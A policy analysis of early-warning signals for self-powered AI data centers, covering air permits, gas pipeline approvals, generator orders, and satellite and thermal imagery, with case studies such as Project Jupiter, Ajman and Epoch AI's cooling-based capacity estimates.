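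Developers who need few permits may still seek tax breaks, which also leave records. Doña Ana County had to act in public when it approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds and a 30-year property tax abatement for Project Jupiter. The bond amount is a very clear sign of the project's planned scale, but it is an upper limit and doesn't commit anyone to build.

### When permits delayed or exposed a project

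The clearest example of a permit holding up an AI data center is in Vineland, New Jersey, where Nebius planned to generate power with 400 megawatts of gas engines. Residents objected, and by mid-2026 Nebius still didn't have the air permit that most of its Microsoft contract depended on.

New Jersey was a difficult place to try this. It is one of several northeastern states where a plant with the potential to emit 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source, and the threshold is lower in areas with the worst air. At the turbine rate calculated above, 400 megawatts would emit about 156 tons a year even with exhaust treatment. Engines differ from turbines, but a plant of that size would have had trouble staying a minor source.

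In May 2026 Nebius signed a 10-year agreement with Bloom for 328 megawatts of fuel cells, of which about 250 are guaranteed. The companies didn't disclose the site. Thomas thinks the fuel cells will probably go to Vineland. If so, the air permit application for engines there gave authorities more useful notice than the agreement, because it showed the town, the technology and the size, while the agreement gives a smaller capacity and no location.

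In Hilliard, Ohio, a utility and Bloom proposed putting 228 fuel cells next to an elementary school to power an Amazon data center. When residents opposed the plan, Amazon and the utility took it to the state siting board instead, according to Innovation Ohio's *“Trap door” in Ohio law allows data centers to build power plants* (2026). This did bypass the city, as the advocacy group says, but it also created a state record of a 73-megawatt plant that air permit thresholds might have missed. The Ohio Power Siting Board's *Staff Report of Investigation* (2025), apparently for this plant, recommended automatic approval on September 22, 2025.

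Local opposition hasn't stopped other plants. In November 2026, voters in the village of Ashville, Ohio, rejected their council's deal with EdgeConneX by 1,469 votes to 331. Sixteen days later, the state board approved the 800-megawatt plant for the site (Thomas 2026, *Ohio Regulators Just Approved a Data Center Gas Plant*). The application listed 66 engines and eight turbines. At the same meeting, the board approved a 1,350-megawatt plant for a campus that Vantage is building. The two approvals raised Ohio's permitted on-site gas capacity for data centers from 1.3 to 3.5 gigawatts.

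The Ashville plant received siting approval well before it could run, since it still needs an air permit and a pipeline. Ohio's incoming governor has promised a conditional moratorium on data centers, which may lead developers to seek approvals before January. A burst of permits like this would reflect politics more than how soon the chips will arrive.

Texas approved permits in an even sharper burst. Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals of grid connections for data centers in August 2026 while the state carried out an audit, according to Associated Press' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). In September he told the state's environmental regulator to pause their permits too. Thomas's team checked the state's air permit database every day and saw no new permits for data center gas plants for almost two months, according to *Texas Just Started Approving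 Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026). In mid-November, after Abbott had lost his bid for re-election, the regulator approved 2.9 gigawatts within a few days, and the total reached about 5 gigawatts later that month.

The database was a good source here because the regulator restarted without telling the public, which Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) criticized. Counts from the same records can still differ. Public Citizen and another group, FracTracker, counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the pause began, according to Baddour's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (2026). Thomas counted only new gas plants, while the groups' total may include smaller approvals, such as changes to existing permits.

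One of the November permits allows Elon Musk's company SpaceX to install 35 mobile gas generators, much like those at Colossus, but this time the permit came before the generators.

Permits are an unreliable sign that a project will be built. In Thomas's mid-2026 survey, about ten times as much on-site generation had only a permit as was under construction or running. Applying is cheap. Before House Bill 15, Ohio's application fee for a power plant was 50 cents per kilowatt, up to $150,000, about what one megawatt of AI computing earns in five days. But Ohio's accelerated approvals expire if continuous construction hasn't started within three years, so an authority can eventually drop abandoned projects from its list.

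### The European Union's threshold

The European Union instead measures a plant by the fuel it can burn rather than the pollution it emits. Its Industrial Emissions Directive requires a permit for any site that burns fuel with a total heat input of 50 megawatts or more, which at 35% efficiency means a power plant of about 17 megawatts. The 100-megawatt plant in the example would be at more than five times the threshold, whether or not it cleaned its exhaust.

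Backup generators count toward a site's total generating capacity under the European rules, so Ireland's environmental regulator has licensed data centers for their diesel generators even when the sites normally run on grid power. Authorities must also let the public take part early in the permit process, and the application must describe the equipment and its emissions. A European developer would have to install less generating capacity to avoid the permit, whereas a US developer can drop out of the major-source program by adding a catalyst.

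The directive also has gaps. It forbids operating without a permit, but whether a developer can start building before getting one depends on national law. It covers combustion, so it might not apply to a campus that runs on fuel cells. National or regional agencies across 27 countries hold the permit files, and none of them has to notify an authority responsible for AI.

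## Gas supply and equipment orders as early notice

The companies that supply a gas-fired site's fuel line and generators know about the project early. DiChristopher and Staines report that more than 80% of the on-site generation announced for North American data centers would run on natural gas. Fuel cells usually run on gas too, so gas records can reveal some of the sites that barely appear in air permits.

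### How much gas a site needs

A generator's heat rate is the fuel energy it uses to make one kilowatt-hour. For the turbines and engines at these sites, 9,500 Btu is a reasonable average. A 100-megawatt plant at full output then needs:

- 100,000 kilowatts × 9,500 Btu = 950 million Btu an hour.
- 950 million × 24 = 22.8 billion Btu a day.
- At about 1,037 Btu per cubic foot, that is 22 million cubic feet a day.

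A 1-gigawatt plant needs 220 million cubic feet of gas a day. That is 228,000 dekatherms, the unit of 1 million Btu that pipeline companies often use. Each million cubic feet a day can supply about 4.5 megawatts, enough for around 1,800 chips on the first section's assumptions.

Gas volume can be a better guide to a site's size than nameplate capacity, because idle spare generators burn no gas. For example, the pipeline planned for Oracle and OpenAI's Project Jupiter in New Mexico could deliver 400,000 dekatherms a day, enough for about 1.75 gigawatts of turbines. Subtracting cooling and losses leaves 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, close to the 1.3 gigawatts that Holbrook and colleagues report. In *Challenge to Energy Transfer’s Green Chile gas pipeline*, a filing for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Slocum counted nearly 3 gigawatts of planned generators. Applying the usual allowance for spares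 to that count would give an estimate of 1.7 gigawatts.

But how much power a pipeline can support depends on the type of generator. Jupiter's developers have since replaced the turbines with 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, which need less gas per kilowatt-hour. The same pipeline could run all of them at about 6,800 Btu per kilowatt-hour, so an authority that assumed turbines could underestimate the plant's output by almost 30%.

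Gas contracts also help test a developer's claims. Energy Transfer, a pipeline company, agreed to supply 150 million cubic feet a day to the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that this much gas would run about 750 megawatts of the engines ordered for the site, while the pending air permit covers 5,230 megawatts. Either more gas contracts will follow or the developer asked for a much larger permit than it expects to use soon.

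Estimates of a site's generation based on its gas contract or pipeline size can be too high. Williams will reserve 164 million cubic feet a day for a large data center in the Northeast that wants gas only for backup power. Its Aristotle pipeline in Ohio feeds several of its data center plants, but Williams built it larger than they need so that it could serve later projects.

### Which pipelines need approval

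FERC must approve pipelines that carry gas in interstate commerce, but it lets established pipeline companies build smaller projects under a "blanket certificate". How closely these projects are scrutinized depends mostly on their cost, according to FERC's *Revisions to the Blanket Certificate Program* (2026), which proposes raising the cost limits.

| Process | Cost limit now | Proposed limit | What the public learns beforehand |
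|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | $14.5 million | $30 million | No public application |
| Prior notice | $41.1 million, temporarily $61.65 million | $86 million | A notice, with about two months to protest |
| Full certificate | None | None | An application and an environmental review |

The temporary cost limit covers projects in service by May 2028 (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Proposes Increased Cost Limits and Other Changes*, 2026). Jupiter's Green Chile pipeline is estimated to cost $60.2 million, less than $1.5 million under the limit, so it qualified for prior notice.

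Green Chile would be 17.8 miles long and cost an average of $3.4 million a mile. At that price, the automatic limit covers about four miles of pipe, and the proposed limit would cover nearly nine. A developer that picked a site close enough to an interstate pipeline could then get gas for more than a gigawatt without any public application to FERC. The commission forbids companies to split projects to stay under the limits, but a short enough line would fall under them as a single project. Howland (2026), in *FERC proposes easing regulatory pathway for gas pipeline, LNG projects*, reported a further effort to loosen the process in October.

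An authority would do better to read each prior notice as FERC publishes it than to rely on FERC's public tracking list, *Major Pipeline Projects Pending* (2026). In late September the list had 35 entries, each with a state, a filing date and a daily volume, but no customer. It also leaves out projects under the blanket program. The authority could subscribe to automatic alerts for any case that matters.

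State agencies usually regulate pipelines that stay within one state. In Texas, that agency is the Railroad Commission. Holbrook and colleagues say that data center developers there increasingly build their own lines, and Crusoe itself filed for the 16-inch pipe to its Abilene plant. The builder of a private line can't use eminent domain, so one landowner who refuses can force a new route. The line may still need federal permits to cross water, which would give an authority another record to look for.

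A site near a pipeline with spare capacity may need little new construction. The gas utility One Gas will supply 20 million cubic feet a day to an Oklahoma data center, enough to generate about 90 megawatts, using existing capacity and minor work on the site. Companies can also truck in compressed gas while they wait for a pipeline. In either case, no one would file a major pipeline application, so an authority would have to learn about the site from the gas supplier.

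### Project Jupiter and the refused route

Green Chile's prior notice was unusually informative. In the Federal Register (2026), FERC wrote that Transwestern, a subsidiary of Energy Transfer, wanted to supply gas to Green Chile Ventures, which would use it to power "an AI/data center". The customer's name meant little, but the notice also gave the county and volume. Oracle later commented on the case under its own name.

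Transwestern filed on January 29, 2026, and planned to start construction in April and deliver gas in August, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Energy Transfer’s 17.7-Mile Gas Pipeline for AI Data Center in New Mexico*. The application therefore promised about six and a half months of warning. (Local officials had approved the project's bonds in 2025, so it wasn't the first sign of the campus.)

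The project then fell behind schedule. In March, New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land. FERC's own staff protested the application on April 13 because Transwestern hadn't filed a document about historic sites, which it never did. FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) explains that the protest turned the request into a full certificate case.

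The federal government was much more helpful to the project. Grant County Beat's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline* reports that the Interior Department cleared a route across 16 miles of federal land after a 14-day environmental review. Less than two miles of the route cross other land, but the state's part was enough to hold up the line. Garcia Richard refused again in July, citing the small revenue for the state and the environmental harm (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*).

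In August, Transwestern moved the pipeline's expected start to February 2027, according to KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026). Oracle said the campus remained on schedule. Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas later, in April or May, and full power only in mid-2028. If they are right, the January filing will have given about 15 months' warning instead of six and a half, entirely because of problems with the route.

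New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, challenged FERC's environmental review in October. He argued that the commission should have studied the data center too, because the pipeline has "no reason to exist other than to provide fuel for Project Jupiter" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review of proposed Project Jupiter gas*). FERC doesn't regulate the campus, but a pipeline with only one customer is very good evidence for an authority that wants early notice, because the authority then only has to find out who is behind that customer.

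The New Mexico Supreme Court paused the campus's air permit process in August and let it continue in September (Salas 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). Energy Transfer has planned another branch line 50 feet from Green Chile, as part of its much larger pipeline to Phoenix. An authority that added up both lines' volumes might count the same campus twice.

### Generators, from years to days

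Orders for generators can come before a gas application. The table below combines unit sizes from Holbrook and colleagues with order dates and makers mostly from Thomas.

| Type | Size of one unit | Time from order to delivery or power | Leading makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large turbines | About 400 MW | Four years or more | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi |
| Aircraft-derived turbines | 30 to 115 MW | 13 months for Abilene's first ten | GE Vernova, ProEnergy |
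| Piston engines | 0.5 to 20 MW | 8 to 19 months at the Monarch campus | Caterpillar, Jenbacher |
| Fuel cells | About 0.3 MW | Up to 7 months in Nebius's plan | Bloom |
| Trailer-mounted turbines | 35 MW | 14 days to install, if one is available | GE Vernova |

Orders for large turbines give the longest warning but are the least useful for detecting self-powered data centers. Thomas found only one such data center that planned to use them. GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi control about 80% of the large-turbine market, and new buyers compete with utilities for delivery slots after 2030. A site that relies on a single 400-megawatt turbine also has no spare if it fails.

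Developers have turned to smaller machines, and sometimes to manufacturers new to the business. Crusoe ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power product. The first deliveries are expected in 2027, more than a year after the order.

The 14 days for a trailer-mounted turbine start when the machine reaches the site, so they don't include the time needed to build or find one. But GE Vernova has shipped more than 350 of them, about 12 gigawatts in all, and an owner can move an existing unit. An authority that wants more than a few weeks' notice would have to hear about the sale or lease rather than the delivery.

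### Why sellers could report orders

Five manufacturers account for 94% of the capacity for which Thomas could identify the equipment:

- Caterpillar has 33%.
- GE Vernova has 32%.
- Bloom has 14%.
- Jenbacher has 11%.
- ProEnergy has 4%.

A reporting duty on these five would therefore have covered nearly all of the machines in his data, about 27 gigawatts. But Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with data center orders of several hundred megawatts each, up from 12 a year earlier, so a duty should apply to any company that sells above a certain amount, not to a fixed list. It should also count the whole order rather than each generator separately, since Meta's El Paso plant would use 813 generators of only 450 kilowatts each.

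Power contractors might be even better placed to report. Companies such as VoltaGrid, Williams and Enchanted Rock sign long contracts to supply electricity to particular sites, and some of them own and run the generators. They usually know the customer, the address, the capacity and the promised start date, while a manufacturer may know only who paid. Oracle announced a 2.3-gigawatt deal with VoltaGrid in October 2025 that included the Shackelford County campus in Texas, about 11 months before Holbrook and colleagues expected the campus to start operating.

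Equipment orders are also more reliable than permits as early notice, because an order normally requires a large deposit. Holbrook and colleagues found a proposed 560-megawatt fuel-cell plant in Texas that got its air permit in under four weeks for a $900 fee. Reporting orders seems feasible, because their firm already tracks binding orders project by project and sells the results to investors. An authority with legal powers should be able to do at least as well.

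### What order reports would miss

Some buyers of gas turbines have no site yet. Holbrook and colleagues describe speculators who pay deposits for turbines and later sell their place in line, in one case for 16% more than the original price, or 46% with all costs included. A report of such an order would give the right number of machines but no location, and the buyer might not be the eventual user. The reporting duty would have to continue through any resale and require an update once someone picks a site.

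Second-hand machines are harder to track. Fermi America bought three used turbines from an industrial operation in New Jersey and six unused ones that a gas export company had ordered. Rented machines are also harder to track, since a machine sold once may be used at several sites over the years.

Manufacturers and service companies could report when a large group of machines starts running at a new address. Caterpillar's engines don't need their first major service until about 20,000 hours, or two and a half years of nearly constant use, but many owners pay for remote monitoring from the start. These reports would catch some resold units, though often too late to count as advance notice.

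The same equipment also goes to customers that have nothing to do with AI. Hospitals buy gas engines, but usually only a few megawatts at a time, so a 50-megawatt threshold would exclude them. Oilfield orders are harder to classify. Good (2026) reports that oilfield service companies already use these small turbines and engines, and can move them from the Permian Basin in Texas straight to data centers. An order from one of these companies might be for drilling, a data center, or first one and then the other.

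A large battery order for the same site would help distinguish an AI data center from other gas users. AI training makes a data center's power use jump and fall faster than gas generators can follow, so developers add batteries to absorb the swings. Williams plans 339 megawatts of batteries beside a 350-megawatt gas plant for Meta in Bowling Green, Ohio. Few other users would need that combination, although a developer could choose flywheels instead of batteries.

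Trade secrecy is the main political obstacle. Nebius and Bloom didn't disclose the site of their fuel cells, and the pipeline company National Fuel is spending $93 million to expand a line for a customer it hasn't named. Competitors could use these details to guess when a rival's chips will start running. Confidential reports to one authority, with penalties for leaks, would address most of this objection, but the public would learn nothing from them.

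### Ranking the signals

| Signal | Lead time in the cases above | How well it points to a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Large turbine order | Four years or more | Poorly, since utilities buy most of them |
| Full pipeline application | 19 months planned for one Louisiana line | Fairly well, if the application describes the customer |
| Order for engines or smaller turbines | 8 to 19 months | Fairly well, if the buyer has a site |
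| Contract with a power supplier | About 11 months | Very well |
| Firm gas contract | About 7 months at Nexus Hubbard | Well, if the supplier names the customer |
| Prior notice for a pipeline | 6.5 months planned at Jupiter | Very well, if the line has one customer |
| Arrival of trailer-mounted turbines | Weeks to about three months | Poorly without other evidence |

The Louisiana pipeline would feed a utility's power plants, which will supply Meta's Hyperion campus through the grid. Even a good lead from gas supply can therefore point to a data center that doesn't generate its own power.

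If an authority could require only one of these reports, a report of the power supplier's contract would probably be best, because it identifies the customer and comes nearly a year ahead. It wouldn't cover companies like xAI that build their own plants. For those, the authority would need reports from equipment sellers, and could use gas volumes to check each plant's size.

### Sites that need no gas

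A site running only on solar panels and batteries would need no fuel line and no air permit for its main power supply. Crusoe is trying this with Redwood, a battery company. Holbrook and colleagues explain that this is difficult off-grid because solar panels and batteries connect through electronics that can't supply the surge of current ordinary circuit breakers need to detect a fault. The developer therefore has to add other equipment. Google is building solar and batteries on a very large scale, but keeps those sites connected to the grid. Thomas found that developers often build gas plants first and promise to add clean energy later.

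The panels would be very hard to hide. If solar panels in a sunny place average a quarter of their rated output, a site that draws a constant 125 megawatts, enough for 50,000 chips, needs at least 500 megawatts of panels, and more to cover battery losses and cloudy weeks. At six acres per megawatt, that is at least 3,000 acres, or nearly five square miles. The developer would have to buy the land and order the batteries first, so an authority could still get early notice if it asked battery makers for the same reports as generator makers.

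## What satellites and thermal cameras can show

A developer can't hide a field of solar panels, and gas turbines are nearly as exposed because they usually stand outdoors with their exhaust stacks. Most of the equipment that cools the chips is usually outdoors too. An authority can photograph all of this from above even if nobody has filed a grid request, applied for a permit or reported an order. Photographs from above revealed xAI's 35 turbines in Memphis.

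### What each resolution shows

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 meters, which is enough to see cleared land and large roofs but not individual turbines. Commercial satellites reach 50 centimeters or better, which is enough to recognize machines by their shapes.

The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit best known for tracking nuclear weapons, has published *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), a guide to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. The guide, written by a trained image analyst, describes what the equipment looks like at known data centers and applies those descriptions to two cases: a site under construction in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus 1.

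| Feature | How it looks from above | Resolution needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land, large roofs | Bare soil, then a big pale rectangle | 10 m |
| Gas turbines | Neat rows facing the same way, with round exhaust stacks and square gray air inlets | 50 cm |
| Backup diesel generators | Thin pale boxes in rows along the building, without fans | 50 cm |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans on top | 50 cm |
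| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans | 30 cm or better |
| Substation | A flat gray lot with transformers and steel frames | 50 cm |

A warehouse can have the same large flat roof as a data center, but it has trucks and loading bays along its edges where a data center has generators and cooling units.

Piston engines are harder to identify than turbines. From above, the rows of small gas generators planned for Meta's El Paso campus could look much like ordinary diesel backup generators or battery containers, which are also plain boxes in rows. An analyst may need a permit or a photograph from the ground to tell the three apart. Other plants put their engines inside a hall, so only the stacks are visible.

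The lack of a visible substation is weak evidence that a site is off-grid. The developer may build one later, and in hot countries such as the UAE, substations may be indoors. An analyst could also mistake a private power plant's transformers for a grid substation.

If a site has substations, images can help estimate how much power comes from the grid. At Colossus 1, the Memphis utility published the capacity of one new substation as 150 megawatts. FAS saw a second substation of about the same size on the far side of the site and inferred that it would supply about another 150 megawatts. That matches xAI's second request to the utility.

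### Ajman: images against press releases

On October 15, 2024, Khazna, a large data center builder in the Middle East, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman, in the UAE. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil, so the announcement was accurate. A sharper image from May, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards there.

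On April 21, 2025, Khazna said in a press release that the steel structures were complete, but the images don't match this claim. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and in late May and June crews were still laying what look like concrete slabs. The metal frame wasn't close to complete until August 22, four months after the press release. FAS allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but nothing in the images fits the claim well.

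Khazna also delayed the site's opening, which it had first promised by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it moved the first phase to December 2026. FAS says most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so an analyst could have doubted the original date from the start. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has since used Ajman's delay to estimate when a similar site will open. Its *OpenAI Stargate UAE* puts the opening of that campus's first two buildings at December 2026, almost 18 months after crews began clearing the land.

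In Ajman, the company's announcements would have led an authority to expect the chips too early. Expecting chips too late is more dangerous for a notice rule, as in Memphis, where the utility's map made a large cluster still seem far off. Images could have corrected that error too, because the turbines were visible.

All of this worked because FAS knew where to look. FAS concludes that satellite images are much better for following construction at a known site than for finding an unknown one, since the buildings may be too generic to recognize. It also found old images easier to obtain than new ones.

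A rough location can be enough to find a data center. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county, and saw a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there because the design matched an Amazon data center in Indiana. While looking for Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

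### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI has the most developed public method for estimating a data center's size from images. It works because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which cooling equipment must remove. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain calls cooling "pretty useful" for estimating power when little else is available.

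The estimate has four steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling equipment, then count the units and the fans on each one.
2. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, using the number and diameter of the fans and the floor space of the unit.
3. Multiply by the number of units and divide by a "cooling overhead", because the equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is IT power. Epoch then multiplies by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, or by 1.4 for most others, to get total site power.
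4. Divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the rest of the server and the network.

The last step is to convert IT power into a number of chips. By Epoch's figures, a chip rated at 1 kilowatt needs about 1.74 kilowatts in all. At that rate, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power would hold about 57,000 chips, compared with 50,000 at the 2 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier.

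Epoch tested the cooling model on a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which industry conversions equate to 48,160 "tons" of cooling at about 4.4 kilowatts each, or 212 megawatts.

That is an impressive match, but a correct cooling figure doesn't establish the amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each finished building there at only 79 megawatts of IT power, so either the towers have a lot of spare capacity or Epoch is using other evidence for the buildings.

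Epoch says the actual cooling capacity could be between half and twice what its model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice, its estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of other reference figures. That range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch tuned the model using the same reference data. Epoch's further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.4.

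Suppose a notice rule applies at 50 megawatts of IT power. If estimates can be off by a factor of two, an authority can be confident that a site is covered only when the estimate is above 100 megawatts, and that it isn't covered only when the estimate is below 25. If estimates can be off by a factor of 1.4, the uncertain range shrinks to about 36 to 70 megawatts. Most of the self-powered campuses in the earlier sections are far above both ranges.

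Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The safest estimates combine several sources. Epoch has six estimates of total power per building at Stargate Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Images of the site show the gas turbines, substations and cooling units, which provide three partly independent checks. A fully off-grid site has no grid substation to measure, but its power plant is a stronger check because it has to supply the whole load.

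### How much Epoch has found

Epoch AI's database lists 96 sites, most of them in the United States, with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. In November 2025, Epoch estimated that the database covered 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, its estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because Epoch has to compare the sites it has found with its estimates of total chip sales.

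The other half may still be visible in satellite images. Epoch looks for the largest sites first, mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and includes a planned site only if construction has started. It expects that it is missing many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could have a lot of computing capacity. Its search is well suited to large American campuses that generate their own power, so it has probably found more than 46% of their capacity. But it learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases, so its coverage is weak evidence of how many secret sites an authority could find with images alone.

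### Thermal cameras

An ordinary satellite image records reflected sunlight, so an idle turbine can look the same as a running one. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so it can show which machines are hot, even at night.

Thermal photographs of the self-powered site in Southaven, which the NAACP used in its case against xAI, show at least nine of the 18 turbines running. If those nine were of average size and at full output, they were producing about 180 to 200 megawatts, enough for roughly 140 to 160 megawatts of IT power. Counting all 18 turbines would have suggested twice as much. The photographs establish only a minimum number of running turbines, and a turbine can run for testing before any chips are on.

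Those photographs were taken from the air, and Epoch sometimes uses drones with thermal cameras. Satellites are beginning to provide similar images. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), a British company, released a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 meters. The company said the image showed which rooftop chillers and transformers were active and which "remain dormant", according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com.

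SatVu has an interest in the result, and the image was probably about two years old when it came out, because the company's first satellite stopped working in 2023 and its second, HotSat-2, didn't launch until March 30, 2026. Payload, a space industry newsletter, reports that SatVu eventually plans enough satellites to pass over a site 20 times a day. At a resolution of 3.5 meters, a trailer-mounted turbine is still only about one pixel wide, so satellites will probably be better at showing that a row of turbines is hot than at counting the running ones.

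Heat can also help distinguish a data center from a warehouse. Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly, while most buildings warm and cool with the sun. An analyst would need both daytime and nighttime images to see this.

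A single warm patch in a coarse image proves much less. In a critique of a paper that blamed data centers for heating the land around them, Masley argues that such readings mostly reflect the buildings, which are hotter than the ground they replaced. Any large new building could produce the same reading.

Thermal images can't provide advance notice, because equipment has to be running before it is hot. They are more useful for enforcement. If a rule forbids a developer from starting its chips until a notice period ends, warm chillers during that period would be strong evidence of a violation, and better evidence than warm turbines.

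### Measuring exhaust gas from orbit

Gas turbines also emit nitrogen oxides, some of which become nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can measure because it absorbs particular wavelengths of sunlight. The European instrument TROPOMI maps nitrogen dioxide worldwide about once a day, in pixels of roughly 5.5 by 3.5 kilometers, and atmospheric scientists have used its data to pick out individual power plants. The detection limit is about 0.11 kilograms of nitrogen oxides a second, or about 3,800 tons a year. In ideal conditions, it falls to about 0.03 kilograms a second, or about 1,000 tons a year.

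An untreated 100-megawatt turbine plant emits about 390 tons a year, as calculated earlier, and a treated one about 39. The smallest plants that this method could detect would therefore be:

| Exhaust | Ordinary conditions | Ideal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | About 1 gigawatt | About 270 megawatts |
| Treated | About 10 gigawatts | About 2.7 gigawatts |

Almost no data center plant that treats its exhaust would show up. The NAACP thinks the 27 unpermitted turbines at Southaven could emit 1,700 tons a year, which falls between the two limits, but they stand beside a large city whose traffic and industry emit the same gas. Nobody seems to have published a detection of an AI data center's power plant by this method. The method also averages many days of measurements, so even a successful detection would come months after the plant started. It might help check whether a very large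 plant is using the exhaust treatment its permit requires.

### What images miss

Self-powered data centers are less likely than others to be too small for satellites to detect. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. They rely on researcher Joshua Clymer's test of a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognized every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

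The cooling equipment explains the cutoff. At about 10 megawatts, a data center may have a row of cooling towers beside a building of only 2,000 square meters. That is unusual in the United States, where only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1 megawatt, the site needs only the kind of chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

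Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that only one analysis supports the 10-megawatt figure. Searching a whole country would also produce false alarms. If the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand buildings, it would produce a thousand false leads in a search of a million.

Even a large site can look ordinary without its developer trying to hide it. Reusing a building, as xAI did at Colossus 1, avoids clearing land. The cooling may also be hard to see. Epoch reports that Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, although one of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. FAS notes that water-cooled chillers are generally indoors.

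A power plant can also be misleading evidence of a self-powered data center. A site with turbines and transformers could be an ordinary power station, and a data center beside a power station may have no connection to it. FAS could identify the utility's power station next to the Ajman site only because it knew the area. A plant that does supply a data center may be off site, like the one in Southaven, which is a mile from Colossus 2. To account for such distances, Epoch counts buildings within about 10 kilometers of each other as one data center if they share a hardware owner or operator.

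Scher and Thiergart point out that images are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. An authority that found a 200-megawatt site with a private gas plant would still need to check a permit or contract, or visit the site, to rule out a bitcoin mine.

Cloud delays satellite images more often than it prevents them. CPR (2026), in slides for a webinar on monitoring data centers, describes a search that compares a Sentinel-2 image of a 6-kilometer square with one from a year earlier. To avoid cloud, the search picks the clearest image from a 30-day window. A window that long is fine for a campus that takes two years to build, but it is a quarter of the 122 days xAI took to build Colossus 1. FAS suggests testing radar satellites, which can take images through cloud.

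Cost limits searches for unknown sites much more than monitoring of known ones. FAS estimates that commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Ohio covers about 116,000 square kilometers, so photographing the whole state once would cost at least $1.7 million. A recent high-resolution image of one site costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, monthly images of all 59 self-powered sites in Thomas's mid-2026 survey would cost about $700,000 a year. An authority would do better to search with free images and buy high-resolution ones only for places where it sees cleared land.

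### The objection from Heim and Pilz

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to FAS's summary, they reasoned that images don't readily show how many chips a building holds, which chips they are, or how much power they use.

FAS accepts that images can't show the chips, but says they can still verify construction without relying on the company's account and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI is more confident in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, because large data centers need massive chillers that are hard to hide, and counting them gives an estimate of capacity within fairly narrow margins.

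Epoch's record since then has been good on power, but its own figures for Google's Omaha campus suggest it has been poor on chips. The table gives computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the building's performance.

| Building | Running from | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
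| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The buildings use the same power, but Epoch expects the fifth to have ten times the computing capacity of the first. Epoch gets none of that difference from the images. It usually infers which chips a building has from its estimates of what each company has bought, and assumes that a chip starts work about three months after its sale. If an owner later replaced the chips in Building 1, the images might hardly change.

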